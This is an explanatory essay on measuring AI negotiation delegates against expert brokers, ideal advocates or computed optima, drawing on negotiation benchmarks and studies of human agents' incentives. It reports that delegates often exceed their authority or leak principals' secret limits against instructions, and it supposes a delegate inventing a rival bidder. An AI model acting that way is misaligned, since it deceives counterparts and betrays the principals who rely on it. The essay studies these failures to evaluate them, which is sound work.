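# Judging AI Negotiation Delegates Against an Expert Advocate or the Best Achievable Result

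## What the delegate is measured against

An AI negotiation delegate is a software agent, usually a large language model with tools, that bargains on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. The other party, called the counterpart, may be a human or another AI system. Firms already use such delegates. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes how Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to settle minor contracts with thousands of suppliers.

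The deal itself is poor evidence of how well the delegate did. A seller who hears that her machine sold for $8,000 does not know whether she could have gotten a better deal, which is what she wanted a good representative to secure.

People turn out to be bad at guessing it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by the company that makes the Claude models, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their real belongings in four parallel runs of one marketplace. In two of the runs chance decided whether a person got the stronger model, Opus 4.5, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. One broken folding bike, with the same seller and the same buyer, fetched $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Across all items Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same thing, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet on a fairness scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the even point, participants gave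 Haiku's deals an average of 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had brought them. (Some of those 11 may simply have liked the items better. The fairness ratings are harder to explain away.)

The share of deals a delegate closes is not much help as a measure either. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 language models haggled over a price with a scripted counterpart. Where a deal was possible, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed one 99.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 99.3% of the time. Despite its slightly higher closing rate, Doubao won only 52% of the money at stake, compared with Claude's 69%.

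So the result needs something to stand beside, and there are several candidates, which do not agree. Comparing them takes a little vocabulary first.

### Surplus, shares and efficient deals

Each party to a negotiation has alternatives if the talks fail, such as taking another offer, keeping the goods or hiring someone else. The best alternative determines the party's reservation value, the worst terms it should accept. The zone of possible agreement is the range between the lowest price the seller should take and the highest price the buyer should pay. If the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, there is no such zone, and a delegate that closes a deal anyway harms at least one party, quite possibly its own principal.

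A party's surplus is how much better a deal is for it than its reservation value. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a benchmark adapted from business-school negotiation exercises, write this as

s = u − b,

where u is what the deal is worth to the party and b is what its best alternative is worth. Add the two parties' surpluses and you have the total surplus. Divide one party's surplus by the total and you have its share. A deal is efficient if no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Where money can move freely between the two sides, as it can through a salary, the efficient deals are those with the largest total surplus.

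When price is the only issue, every price in the zone is efficient, and the parties can only divide a fixed sum. With a second issue, the size of the sum can depend on the terms they choose. Suppose a firm and a candidate are settling her salary and start date. She has another offer that she values as much as $90,000 from this firm with a September start. The firm has another applicant, and would pay her at most $100,000 for a September start. A June start is worth $8,000 more to the firm, which has a project waiting, but would cost her $2,000 because she would have to cancel a trip.

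| Deal | Her surplus | Firm's surplus | Total | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $95,000, September | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| $97,000, September | $7,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 | 70% |
| $98,000, June | $6,000 | $10,000 | $16,000 | 38% |
| $101,000, June | $9,000 | $7,000 | $16,000 | 56% |

Going from $95,000 in September to $98,000 in June leaves both sides better off. Negotiation teachers call this creating value, because she gives up something that matters little to her but a lot to the firm, and the firm pays her for it. Going from $98,000 to $101,000, with June settled, only moves $3,000 from the firm to her, which is called claiming value.

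Her share of the surplus is misleading on its own. She gets 70% of it at $97,000 with a September start and only 56% at $101,000 with a June start, but the June deal leaves her $2,000 better off. A delegate scored on share would have a reason to push for a higher salary without trying to change the start date.

Efficiency alone is no better a measure, because it doesn't show how the two sides divide the surplus. A June start at $92,100 is perfectly efficient but leaves her only $100 ahead of her other offer. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract, and the models captured 95.4% of the total surplus available, before any charge for delay. But when models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models, so a purchasing department couldn't infer its own share from the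 95.4%.

### The machine sale

Most of what follows uses a simpler case, in which a principal wants to sell a machine. A dealer will pay her $6,000 for it, so that is her reservation value. There is one other buyer. Neither she nor her delegate knows the most he would pay, but they have good reason to think any amount from $6,000 to $10,000 is equally likely. The delegate negotiates a sale to him at $8,000, but he would have paid up to $9,600.

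The zone of possible agreement therefore ran from $6,000 to $9,600, for a total surplus of $3,600. The principal got $2,000 of it, or 56%, and the buyer got $1,600. Because price was the only issue, any deal in the zone would have been efficient, including this one.

The principal and the delegate know about the dealer and the range. The $9,600 is the buyer's secret, and in ordinary life it usually remains secret. An evaluator knows it only if she wrote the buyer's instructions, as benchmark designers do, or if it comes out afterwards.

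### Four yardsticks for the sale

The most natural comparison is with an expert. Experienced equipment brokers sell the same machine as the delegate, with the same facts and to the same sort of buyer, and their results become the expert benchmark. This benchmark is useful to a customer deciding whether to hire a broker or subscribe to software. Researchers have mostly used people with less expertise. Zhu and colleagues used business students who had taken a negotiation course, and *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in multi-party bargaining, uses people playing without AI as its baseline. An expert benchmark is known to be achievable because someone has achieved it, but it also reflects any problems with how the experts work, such as a commission that rewards a quick sale. Equal totals can also hide differences in conduct. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent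 Bargaining* (2025) warns that total surplus alone would have made some language models look like substitutes for human negotiators, although they traded quite differently and passed up different opportunities.

An ideal advocate is an imagined representative who is competent, loyal, bound by stated rules of conduct, and fully informed of the principal's interests. Comparing the delegate with this advocate shows whether the principal got the representation she was owed. A court would ask about that if she sued, and so would a regulator writing rules for delegates. The comparison also covers things the price doesn't show, such as whether the delegate lied to the buyer, let slip that she would take $6,000, or knew that she needed the floor space by Friday.

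Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, turned part of this into automatic checks based on the duties that American agency law puts on human agents. The delegate must not accept terms worse than the principal's limit, exceed its authority, or reveal her secrets. Across 17 open-weight models, 48% of the agreements broke at least one of those duties. Of those, 29% still left the principal better off than her limit, so checking the price alone would not have exposed the breach. Liu also measured the effect of revealing the limit. A simple rule-based delegate that kept it secret earned on average 0.70 of the surplus that a faithful agent could reach. When Liu added a single sentence stating the limit, that fell to zero. This is a worst case, because Liu's scripted counterpart responds to a disclosed limit by offering exactly that limit and refusing to move. Today's language models often fail to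 exploit such a disclosure.

The hindsight optimum is the best result that someone who knew the counterpart's private information could have obtained, and it doesn't take the delegate's conduct into account. For the machine, it is a price at or just under $9,600. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* uses this kind of ceiling, where a deal at the counterpart's limit scores 1 and a deal at the principal's own limit scores 0. *Choose Your Agent* also uses one, and its theoretical optimum assumes that everybody's valuations are public. A regulator might want such figures over thousands of test sales, to see whether people with cheap delegates systematically lose out to people with expensive ones. A developer might want them because they put easy and hard cases on one scale. The hindsight optimum is a harsh way to judge a single sale, since it penalizes the delegate for not knowing the buyer's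 private information.

A less demanding benchmark is the ex-ante optimum, the highest expected result obtainable with the information available when the choices were made. Comparing the delegate's result with it shows whether the delegate could have done better given what it knew. Developers need to know this before changing anything, because a shortfall that no strategy could have avoided is not a bug. The optimum can't be determined until the other conditions are specified, such as whether the seller may name only one price or haggle for ten rounds, whether she may bluff, and how the buyer responds to a refusal. Here, "the best achievable result" means the ex-ante optimum for a stated protocol, rules of conduct, information available and assumption about counterparts.

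Zhang and colleagues could compute such an optimum because they had written the counterpart's behaviour, including the probability that it accepts a given offer. They claim only that it is optimal for their simulator, not that it is the best anyone could do against people. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.3% against that optimum, compared with 69% of the full zone. The choice of reference also changes the order at the top, even though the delegates and negotiations are the same. GLM-5.1 comes second by share of the zone and first against the computed optimum. The gap is well inside the margin of error, so it is not a sound basis for choosing a vendor.

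### Where the yardsticks disagree

The $8,000 deal looks mediocre against the hindsight optimum, because the delegate left $1,600 behind and took only 56% of the available gain. Measured against the ex-ante optimum, the delegate may have made no mistake. If the rules allowed the seller only one take-it-or-leave-it offer, $8,000 is the price that does best on average over buyers with limits between $6,000 and $10,000. If the rules allowed several rounds of haggling, the best achievable result depends on how such buyers behave, and $8,000 could be too low.

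What the experts would have got is an empirical question that calculation can't settle. If brokers facing this buyer average $8,500, the principal has a reason to hire one, even if the delegate's price was faultless under the one-price rule. The brokers may have walked round the machine with the buyer and noticed how badly he wanted it, information the delegate never had. If they average $7,600 instead, the delegate is a bargain, and the $1,600 it did not get is no reason to avoid it.

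Comparing the delegate with an ideal advocate could reverse any of these verdicts. Suppose the delegate reached $8,000 by inventing a rival bidder at $7,900. The principal receives the same amount as in an honest sale at that price, and every score computed from the price is the same. But an advocate whose rules forbid lying would not have invented the bidder, and might have had to settle for less. Whether the delegate did well therefore depends on whether the standard includes rules of conduct, which somebody has to decide before looking at the result.

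The two standards diverge further if the buyer's maximum is $7,500 and the one-price rule holds. The delegate asks $8,000, the buyer leaves, and the principal takes the dealer's $6,000. With hindsight, this is a failure that cost her up to $1,500. By the ex-ante standard, the delegate made the same flawless decision as before but had worse luck. A principal who judges delegates one sale at a time will fire this one and keep another that made the same decision with better luck.

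Microsoft tried to separate luck from skill by scoring the process as well. At each step of a negotiation, the benchmark compares the delegate's action with that of a "reasonable agent", a fixed procedure that gathers the facts, opens with a position good for the principal, and concedes only when better options have run out. It classes a delegate as lucky if the outcome is good but the process is poor, and as ineffective if the reverse is true. When buying a product from a seller, three of the four models tested, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were classed as ineffective about 90% of the time. They did mostly what the procedure prescribes but still gave away most of the surplus. Microsoft interprets this as a gap in capability, but it could equally mean that the procedure omits much of what makes a negotiator good, in which case matching it is weak evidence of competence.

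Verdicts can also differ depending on how much delay matters. The 95.4% that Liang and Xu report is measured against the most that buyer and seller could have made together if both had known everything. The study also compares the models with an equilibrium, which is how two perfectly rational players with the same private information would bargain. Those players would settle in 1.25 rounds on average, while the models took 2.98. If a deal loses value over time, the delay wipes out 21–34% of the total surplus, depending on how patient the parties are. The models therefore come close to the best achievable result for a firm restocking a warehouse at leisure, but fall far short of it for one whose production line is standing idle.

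## Choosing the human expert

An evaluator who compares a delegate with human experts has to decide who counts as an expert. She can go by certificates, years in the trade, colleagues' opinions, or the prices that brokers get in a test. She also has to decide whether the delegate must match a typical expert or the best one, and what conditions they will all work under. Any of these decisions can reverse the verdict on the same delegate.

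### Ten brokers and one delegate

Suppose she hires actors to play the buyer in the machine sale. Every broker meets the same actors, whose limits vary slightly around $9,600 so that no broker can learn the number. When a sale falls through, she records the $6,000 the dealer would pay. She also asks each broker to name the three best of the other nine. The scores are invented.

| Broker | Years in the trade | Certified | Colleagues naming them | Average price |
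|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | 28 | yes | 5 | $7,700 |
| Baker | 24 | yes | 7 | $8,300 |
| Cole | 21 | no | 4 | $7,500 |
| Dunn | 17 | yes | 3 | $7,900 |
| Ellis | 14 | yes | 1 | $7,600 |
| Flynn | 11 | no | 6 | $8,800 |
| Grant | 9 | yes | 1 | $7,800 |
| Hale | 6 | no | 2 | $8,600 |
| Irwin | 4 | yes | 0 | $7,400 |
| Jones | 2 | no | 1 | $9,000 |

The delegate sells to the same actors and averages $8,000.

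| Standard | Price to beat | The delegate is |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six certified brokers | $7,783 | above |
| Average of the three with the longest careers | $7,833 | above |
| Median of all ten | $7,850 | above |
| Average of all ten | $8,060 | below |
| Average of the three whom colleagues name most | $8,267 | below |
| Average of the three with the best prices | $8,800 | below |
| Top tenth, which here means Jones | $9,000 | below |

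The right standard depends on what the principal would otherwise do. If she would pick a broker at random from a directory, the fair comparison is the average, $8,060, because that is the result she can expect. From the median, she learns only that half the brokers in the directory do better than $7,850. Jones's $9,000 matters to her if she could hire Jones, but she would probably never find a broker with two years' experience, no certificate and praise from only one person.

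The main advantage of certificates and years of experience is that they are easy to check. Colleagues know more, but they mostly see how a broker talks and whether her deals close, and they rarely learn what the buyer would have paid. Records of real sales are hard to compare because one broker may have had newer machines or keener buyers. The remaining option is to test every broker on the same brief. But according to *In Search of Master Negotiators* (2023), negotiation scholars have no generally accepted way to evaluate performance in classrooms or competitions, and outcome-based measures are useful only in simulations that can be scored.

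Choosing experts by their results also rewards luck. Jones probably came top partly because a few sales happened to go well, and that luck won't repeat. If the evaluator uses the same sales to pick Jones and to set the standard, she sets it too high. She should pick the best brokers on one set of sales and set the standard from their results on another.

Taking the best of several experts' results on each sale raises the standard further. Two equally good brokers might each get $7,500 half the time and $8,500 the other half, independently of one another. Each averages $8,000, but the better of their two results averages $8,250, because both get the low price only one time in four. But the principal has one machine to sell and can't know beforehand which broker would get the higher price.

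A comparison of experts should also count the sales they fail to close. In *Entrepreneurs' negotiation behavior* (Artinger, Vulkan and Shem-Tov, 2014), entrepreneurs and other people negotiated by online chat for up to £350. The entrepreneurs closed fewer deals but made more on the ones they closed. Whether that is good for a principal depends on how many deals are lost and how much more the others bring in. A tough broker who sells seven machines in ten at $8,400 leaves her clients with $7,680 per machine on average, if a dealer pays $6,000 for each of the other three. An easier-going broker who sells nine in ten at $8,000 leaves hers with $7,800, but would look worse if only completed sales were compared.

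### Giving both the same job

Brokers and AI delegates usually work under different conditions. A broker may inspect the machine, spend a week on the sale, phone the principal to ask whether she would accept less for cash, and charge 10%. An AI delegate typically gets a written brief and replies in seconds.

If the evaluator gives the human expert and the AI delegate the same brief, deadline and access to the principal, the difference in price reflects bargaining skill. She can instead let each work as usual to compare what a customer would get from each service, but then she has to subtract their fees. A broker who sells at $8,500 and takes a 10% commission leaves the principal $7,650, so a delegate that sells at $8,000 is the better choice unless it costs more than $350.

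An experiment on persuasion gives some idea of how much the conditions can matter. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people who included the winners of an online persuasion tournament and world championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. The AI that had beaten the experts kept its lead after the researchers gave them a tool for practising against it. The coached experts tied with it only when the researchers made it reply at human speed, in messages of human length.

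Much of the advantage therefore came from supplying more information faster. A customer who uses the AI benefits from that speed, so there is no reason to remove it from a test meant to guide her purchase. The slowed-down version is the relevant test of whether an AI has better judgement than an expert.

The medium can also change the standard, even when the average result barely changes. In *Language of Bargaining*, Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023) paid participants from university behavioural labs to haggle over a house, once by voice and once by exchanging only numbers. The average price was $229,800 with talk and $229,900 without, but the standard deviation was $3,100 with talk and $10,400 without. An evaluator who compares a delegate with the average negotiator could therefore use either version. If she compares it with the top tenth, the numbers-only version is likely to set a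 much higher standard, even though the people are no more skilled.

### Whether practice makes an expert

People improve with practice when they get quick, clear feedback. A broker learns the sale price but seldom the most the buyer would have paid, so she can concede too early for thirty years and still believe she negotiates well. This is a reason to doubt that a long career indicates skill, and the research on whether it does is mixed.

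In *Experts, amateurs, and refrigerators*, Neale and Northcraft (1986) gave expert and amateur negotiators a task that was new to them. Artinger and colleagues report that the experts did better, which Neale and Northcraft attributed to a better understanding of the negotiation process. But the framing of the task and the constraints on performance influenced both groups' results. A framing effect occurs when, for example, people bargain differently over the same sums depending on whether they are described as losses or gains. Because the experts were working outside their own field, the experiment can't show whether they would resist such effects better inside it.

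Some skills seem to come with practice more readily than others. Thompson's *The Influence of Experience on Negotiation Performance* found that people who had learned to trade one issue against another, as the job candidate does when she accepts a June start for a higher salary, could do it again in different negotiations, but they remained poor at recognising where both sides wanted the same thing. Poor feedback would explain this, because negotiators get no sign that they have overlooked a shared interest. In an experiment by Steinel (2007), neither experience alone nor advice alone led negotiators to change their strategies or find more of the available joint gains.

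Training looks more promising. McGuire and Drost (2022), in *A Framework for Facilitating Acquisition and Improvement of Negotiation Skills*, compared trained and untrained pairs of business students at a large public university. The trained pairs reached more and better agreements.

Trained students may be able to stand in for professionals, who are expensive and hard to recruit. Herbst and Schwarz (2011), in *How Valid Is Negotiation Research Based on Student Sample Groups?*, compared professionals with trained and untrained students. The trained students did better than the untrained ones, and the professionals did not significantly outperform the trained students. Herbst later told the University of Potsdam (2016) that people learn quickly at the beginning, and that a trained newcomer's results need not differ much from those of an experienced professional.

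This finding is convenient for researchers but is a problem for an expert benchmark. If trained students do about as well as professionals, professional status doesn't indicate unusual skill, and a delegate that matches the average professional is only about as good as people who took a course. The professionals may instead have been better by a margin too small for the study to detect. Either way, the finding is about groups, so a class of students can't substitute for an individual like Jones.

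### Business students against GPT-5

Zhu and colleagues rely on Herbst and Schwarz's result in taking students fresh from a negotiation course as their human baseline.

In one exercise, 23 pairs of students negotiated the terms of a job offer, including salary, start date and location. On average they reached 0.874 of the maximum joint surplus. Zhu and colleagues had 13 models negotiate the same case, each against a copy of itself. GPT-5 averaged 0.960 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.800. Three models did significantly better than the students and six did significantly worse. The researchers then added planning software that kept notes on the counterpart's priorities and worked out tactics before each message. With this software, Claude Opus 4.5's average rose to 0.903, and no model did significantly worse than the students.

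These averages include only the negotiations in which both sides recorded the same valid terms. GPT-5 achieved this in 19 of its 20 attempts, so the exclusion hardly affects its average. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the planning software, achieved it in 12 of 20. Its average of 0.860 is not statistically different from the students' average, but it would be 0.516 if the other eight attempts counted as zero. Some of those eight may have failed because of clerical errors rather than breakdowns in the talks, but the principal would have no contract either way.

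The bigger limitation is that GPT-5's 0.960 belongs to two copies jointly, while a loyal delegate works for only one principal.

In two other exercises, students negotiated directly against GPT-5. In the simpler one, students sold a small property, with price as the only issue and $200,000 of surplus to divide. Over 68 sessions, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus, about $120,600 a sale. Its lead was significant both with and without the planning software.

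However, the students were always the sellers. No student buyers faced student sellers in this case, so it isn't clear how much of the 60.3% was due to the buyer's role, though it could be a large share. Zhu and colleagues ranked the models against each other using a similar case, in which a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of a job. Their statistical estimates imply that two equally skilled models would split the surplus in that case about 62 to 38 because one role is stronger. The property sale may favour the buyer, the seller or neither, so to use it as an expert benchmark, an evaluator would need to know what a good human buyer gets from the same sellers.

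The hiring exercise avoids this problem, because the researchers assigned the roles at random. Students negotiated seven issues as either recruiter or candidate, soon after coaching on this type of negotiation, and GPT-5 had the planning software. Over 40 sessions GPT-5 took 46.2% of the surplus and the students took 53.8%. The difference is not statistically significant, and the uncertainty is wide, with a 95% confidence interval for the students' share from 44.5% to 62.9%. Zhu and colleagues conclude only that they have no evidence of a medium-sized or larger difference. (In both exercises they drew the sessions from completed deals, which made up 92% or 93% of the total.)

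It is unclear how well these students represent experts. They come from one school, and fewer than half were known to be MBA students (28 of the 68 in the property sale and 18 of the 40 in the hiring case). Most of the others were in other business programmes. They had course credit, individual feedback and a written assignment on their own performance to motivate them. There was also a $200 lottery, but it rewarded completing a deal, which if anything is a reason to give in. Zhu and colleagues reply that a review of 74 experiments found that money did not substantially change average bargaining behaviour, and that training matters more.

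That is a fair defence of the students' effort, but they were not experienced brokers. The study supports the narrower claim that GPT-5 could compete with people who had just taken a good negotiation course. This is the right comparison for a small firm that would otherwise send a recent business graduate, but it is much less useful to a firm that would hire a specialist.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stronger models, which probably negotiate better, although a newer model may not improve on every exercise. GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5 but scored lower on the job offer exercise without the planning software, averaging 0.924.

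### When people settle in the middle

A comparison less flattering to AI comes from Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, who took their human data from Heddaya and colleagues' house sale. The seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000. In the version with talk, the people's median price was $230,000, exactly halfway. Four small OpenAI models, each negotiating 100 times against itself, did not settle there:

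| Negotiator | Median price | Seller's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% |

Shah and colleagues see the midpoint as a sign that people read the other side and balance the two interests. Some of the model sellers, by contrast, often revealed their limits early, against instructions. (The human participants would have forfeited their earnings for doing so.)

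But the midpoint is poor evidence of expertise. If buyers and sellers come from the same pool of people, a price in the middle means that the two sides were evenly matched, whether both were good or both were bad. By the same reasoning, a model that sells to itself for $225,000 has done terribly as the seller and perfectly as the buyer. Its principal would have to test it against other counterparts to learn which result to expect.

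The instructions may also have contributed. Shah and colleagues print the buyer's instructions for some variants of the case, and these name a target price of $225,000, which is also the seller's secret limit. If the main version did the same, the model buyers were partly following instructions when they opened at that price.

The people were not experts either. They earned about $23 an hour, and some of them agreed to prices beyond their own limits, which a professional should have refused. Heddaya and colleagues report a standard deviation of $10,400 for prices in the numbers-only version, but it could not have exceeded $5,000 if every price had been between the limits of $225,000 and $235,000.

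Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only four small models, which is too few to establish that. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. On the job offer, GPT-4.1 reached 0.805 of the joint surplus, well below the students, while GPT-5 reached 0.960.

### Comparisons with working professionals

Newer studies use stronger models, but some of the largest, including Liang and Xu's, test them only against each other. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes research on which of five leading models does best when two AI agents bargain. Such work can help a customer choose between AI delegates, but not decide whether to hire a broker instead.

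In studies that included people, the models and the people bargained differently even when their totals were similar. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) reports that in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, the models made cautious proposals that were usually accepted, while the people conceded less and were refused more often. Artinger and colleagues found a similar contrast among humans, with the entrepreneurs bargaining harder. An evaluator who picks hard bargainers as her experts may therefore find that the delegate closes more deals than they do but earns less on each. She will have to include the failed negotiations to know which is better for the principal.

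Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI was nearly three times as effective at raising real donations to Save the Children, even though canvassers learn at once whether somebody has given and so have the quick feedback that brokers lack.

The result makes it plausible that AI delegates could also beat professional negotiators, but a negotiator has to withhold information as well as persuade. A charity canvasser has no reservation value to hide and can only gain by saying more about the charity. If a delegate selling a machine talks as freely, it may tell the buyer that the owner needs the floor space by Friday.

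## Removing the expert's own interests from the score

A broker can cost her client money without making any mistakes, because she is also bargaining for her own income. She wants a quick sale without much more work. Economists call the client's loss an agency cost, and the prices professionals negotiate generally include one.

A customer choosing between a broker and a software subscription should include in the comparison what she would lose to the broker's self-interest, since any broker she hires will have interests of his own. But an evaluator who wants to know what a loyal expert would have obtained has to remove that loss, so she needs a rough estimate of its size.

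### What another $10,000 is worth to the agent

Most of the evidence comes from house sales. Under the traditional American arrangement, the seller pays a commission of 6%. Half goes to the buyer's side, and the seller's agent splits the other half with her firm, which leaves her with 1.5% of the price. If the price rises by $10,000, the seller keeps $9,400 and the agent gets $150.

Suppose the owner has an offer of $400,000. Waiting a few more weeks for a better one would cost the agent $600 in time and advertising and the owner $1,000 in interest and upkeep. The agent gains only if the price rises by more than $40,000, while the owner gains if it rises by more than $1,064. If the likely rise is $10,000, the owner should wait, but the agent would prefer that she sell now. The owner decides, but she relies largely on the agent's advice about what the house could fetch, which she can't easily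 check.

A broker selling the machine for a 10% commission has a stronger incentive, but she still gets only $50 more for raising the price from $8,000 to $8,500. Reputation helps somewhat, because satisfied clients recommend their brokers, but clients rarely know whether they could have got more.

### Agents selling their own houses

If commissions make agents settle early, agents should hold out longer when selling their own homes. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) tested this on nearly 100,000 home sales in the Chicago area, about 3% of which were agents' own homes. After controlling for each house's recorded features and for 61 words and phrases in the listings, it found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than comparable houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $400,000 house that premium is $14,800, of which an agent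 working for a client would earn $222. The gap was larger where agents had a bigger information advantage over their clients, which is consistent with agents exploiting that advantage.

Rutherford, Springer and Yavas (2005), in *Conflicts between principals and agents*, had already found that agents sold their own houses for about 4.5% more than their clients' houses, with no difference in selling time. Impatience to close clients' sales doesn't easily explain this result. If agents don't wait longer to sell their own houses, they must be working or bargaining harder, or else they own better houses.

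Levitt and Syverson worried about the last possibility. An agent sees hundreds of houses and may buy one with good light and a quiet street, which a database doesn't record. In *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018) tried to capture such qualities from the free-text remarks in listings in Phoenix and Atlanta. They picked out more than 1,000 words and phrases that helped predict either the price or whether the owner was an agent. Without the text, they found the familiar premium of 3 to 4%. With it, the premium fell to 1.7% in Phoenix and was no longer statistically significant in Atlanta. They concluded that agents do not necessarily get more for their own houses than for similar houses belonging to clients. Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020) reach the same conclusion in the published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information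 about Asset Values?*.

This is the most serious challenge to the 3.7% figure, but controlling for the text may remove too much of the effect. Agents write the remarks, and they sometimes tell buyers that the seller is "highly motivated". An agent who writes that about a client, but not about herself when selling her own house, has weakened the client's position. If a statistical model includes the phrase as a characteristic of the house, the lower price will look normal for such a house, even though some of the reduction is an agency cost.

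Agents may also choose better times to buy and sell. According to *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions*, sellers with a real estate licence got about 1.6%, or $3,200, more than other sellers, and agents' spouses, siblings and parents got about the same premium. The relatives' premium suggests that agents can get more for someone else when they care about that person. But both groups also appeared to choose better times to buy and sell. If an evaluator gives her test brokers a machine to sell this week, she should not raise their standard to include gains from better timing.

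The distortion also varies with the job. In *Is there a Principal-Agency Problem with Real Estate Agents in Rental Markets?*, Lopez (2022) found that agents got only about 1% more rent for themselves or their families than for other landlords. Some of what clients lose may come from overwork. *Agent Listing Inventory and Sales Performance Study 2013* (2014), which used listings from the American east coast, found that agents with more listings tended to sell for less and took substantially longer. An expert who handles one test sale at a time won't have that problem, and a delegate that can run many negotiations at once may not have it either.

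### Selling without an agent

The comparison with agents' sales of their own property estimates how much clients lose from an agent's disloyalty. Testing whether the agent's skill makes up for that loss requires a comparison with owners who sell without an agent.

That comparison is difficult because American agents traditionally controlled access to the multiple listing service, the shared database where most buyers look. *Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?* (Bernheim and Meer, 2008) studied a market without this problem. Stanford University owns the land under several hundred homes, lets only faculty and some senior staff buy them, and lists them for free whether or not the seller has a broker. The study covered 755 sales over about 28 years, 133 of them with a broker.

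Homes sold through brokers fetched higher prices but were also larger, and the price difference essentially disappeared once Bernheim and Meer allowed for recorded features. They then compared sales of the same home at different times and found that using a broker reduced the price by 5.9 to 7.7%, before any commission. In 2006 they gave the university's housing office a draft, which circulated among homeowners, and the share of sellers using brokers fell from 59.5% to 28.6% the next year.

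Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné (2007), in *The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms*, compared brokers' sales in a more ordinary market with those of owners who used the website FSBOMadison.com. Brokers made no difference to the price, but owners on the website took longer to sell and were less likely to find a buyer. Bernheim and Meer point out that if access to the main database alone raises prices, the brokers' other services must have lowered them by about as much.

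Stanford's housing market is unusual because buyers and sellers work for the same employer and sellers don't need help reaching buyers. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt professionals' prices as an expert standard. If a Stanford broker sells a house for $400,000, the estimates imply that the owner would have got about $425,000 to $433,000 without a broker. Adding 3.7% to the broker's price gives only $414,800, so a delegate could beat the corrected expert price and still do worse than an owner selling alone.

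### Hourly fees, contingent fees and failed deals

Lawyers' fees can distort settlements in either direction. Suppose a defendant offers $90,000, and that another 100 hours of legal work would raise the expected award to $105,000. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour would bill $30,000 for the extra work, so fighting on would leave her client $15,000 worse off on average. A lawyer on a contingent fee of one third would earn only $5,000 more for the same 100 hours, while her client would gain $10,000. The hourly lawyer has a reason to reject an offer her client should take, and the contingent-fee lawyer has a reason to take one her client should reject. (Lawyers also misjudge their chances in court, which is a different problem.)

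An evaluator therefore can't correct lawyers' results by adding a fixed percentage. She has to know how the lawyer charged and whether the figures are before or after fees. The right decision for the client also depends on the fee, so the evaluator has to specify who pays for the extra hours before she can determine what a loyal lawyer would have done.

Fees can also stop a deal altogether. *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes* (Bazerman, Neale and colleagues, 1992) found that using an agent made the parties less likely to agree in laboratory negotiations over the sale of property. One possible reason is that the fee can eliminate the bargaining zone. If the seller needs $200,000 and the buyer will pay at most $210,000, they can make a deal between themselves. With a 6% commission, the seller needs a price of at least $212,766 to keep $200,000, which is more than the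 buyer will pay. The study also found that agents' percentage commission was lower when the bargaining zone was smaller, so agents may give up some of their fee to save a sale.

An evaluator should count a broker's failed sales at the dealer's price, but the commission may have caused some of those failures. To find out what a loyal expert could achieve, she should let the test brokers negotiate as if no commission came out of the price.

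### When the expert's own interests help the client

In *Disputing Through Agents* (1994), Gilson and Mnookin argue that the expert's own interests can help as well as harm, because lawyers meet each other again and their clients usually don't.

Their example is a dispute over $100 in which each side holds some unfavourable information. If both disclose everything, each gets $50. If both hide what they can, each spends $15 extracting some of the other's information and ends up with $35. If only one hides, that side gets $70 and the other gets $15. Hiding pays better whatever the other side does, so two clients acting for themselves will both hide and get $35 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave both parties worse off.

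Lawyers with a reputation for cooperation offer a solution. Each client announces her choice of lawyer before the case begins. If the other side hires a fighter, she can cheaply replace her cooperative lawyer with one. Changing lawyers becomes expensive once the case begins, because the new lawyer has to learn the case from scratch. A cooperative lawyer will refuse to hide documents if her client asks, since she would lose more by damaging her reputation than the client could offer her. So if both clients begin the case with cooperative lawyers, each gets $50.

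A purely loyal lawyer would do worse. Once the other side had disclosed its information, she would hide her client's and take the $70. The other side would expect this and hide its information too, so each would get $35. An evaluator who removes all the lawyer's own interests might set the standard at $70, which no one can reach against a sensible opponent, or at $35, which real lawyers already beat. It makes more sense to remove the fee incentive and keep the concern for reputation.

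Gilson and Mnookin also warn that two lawyers could prolong a dispute together because both profit from it, and that reputation offers no protection if the other side can't tell when a lawyer has stopped cooperating.

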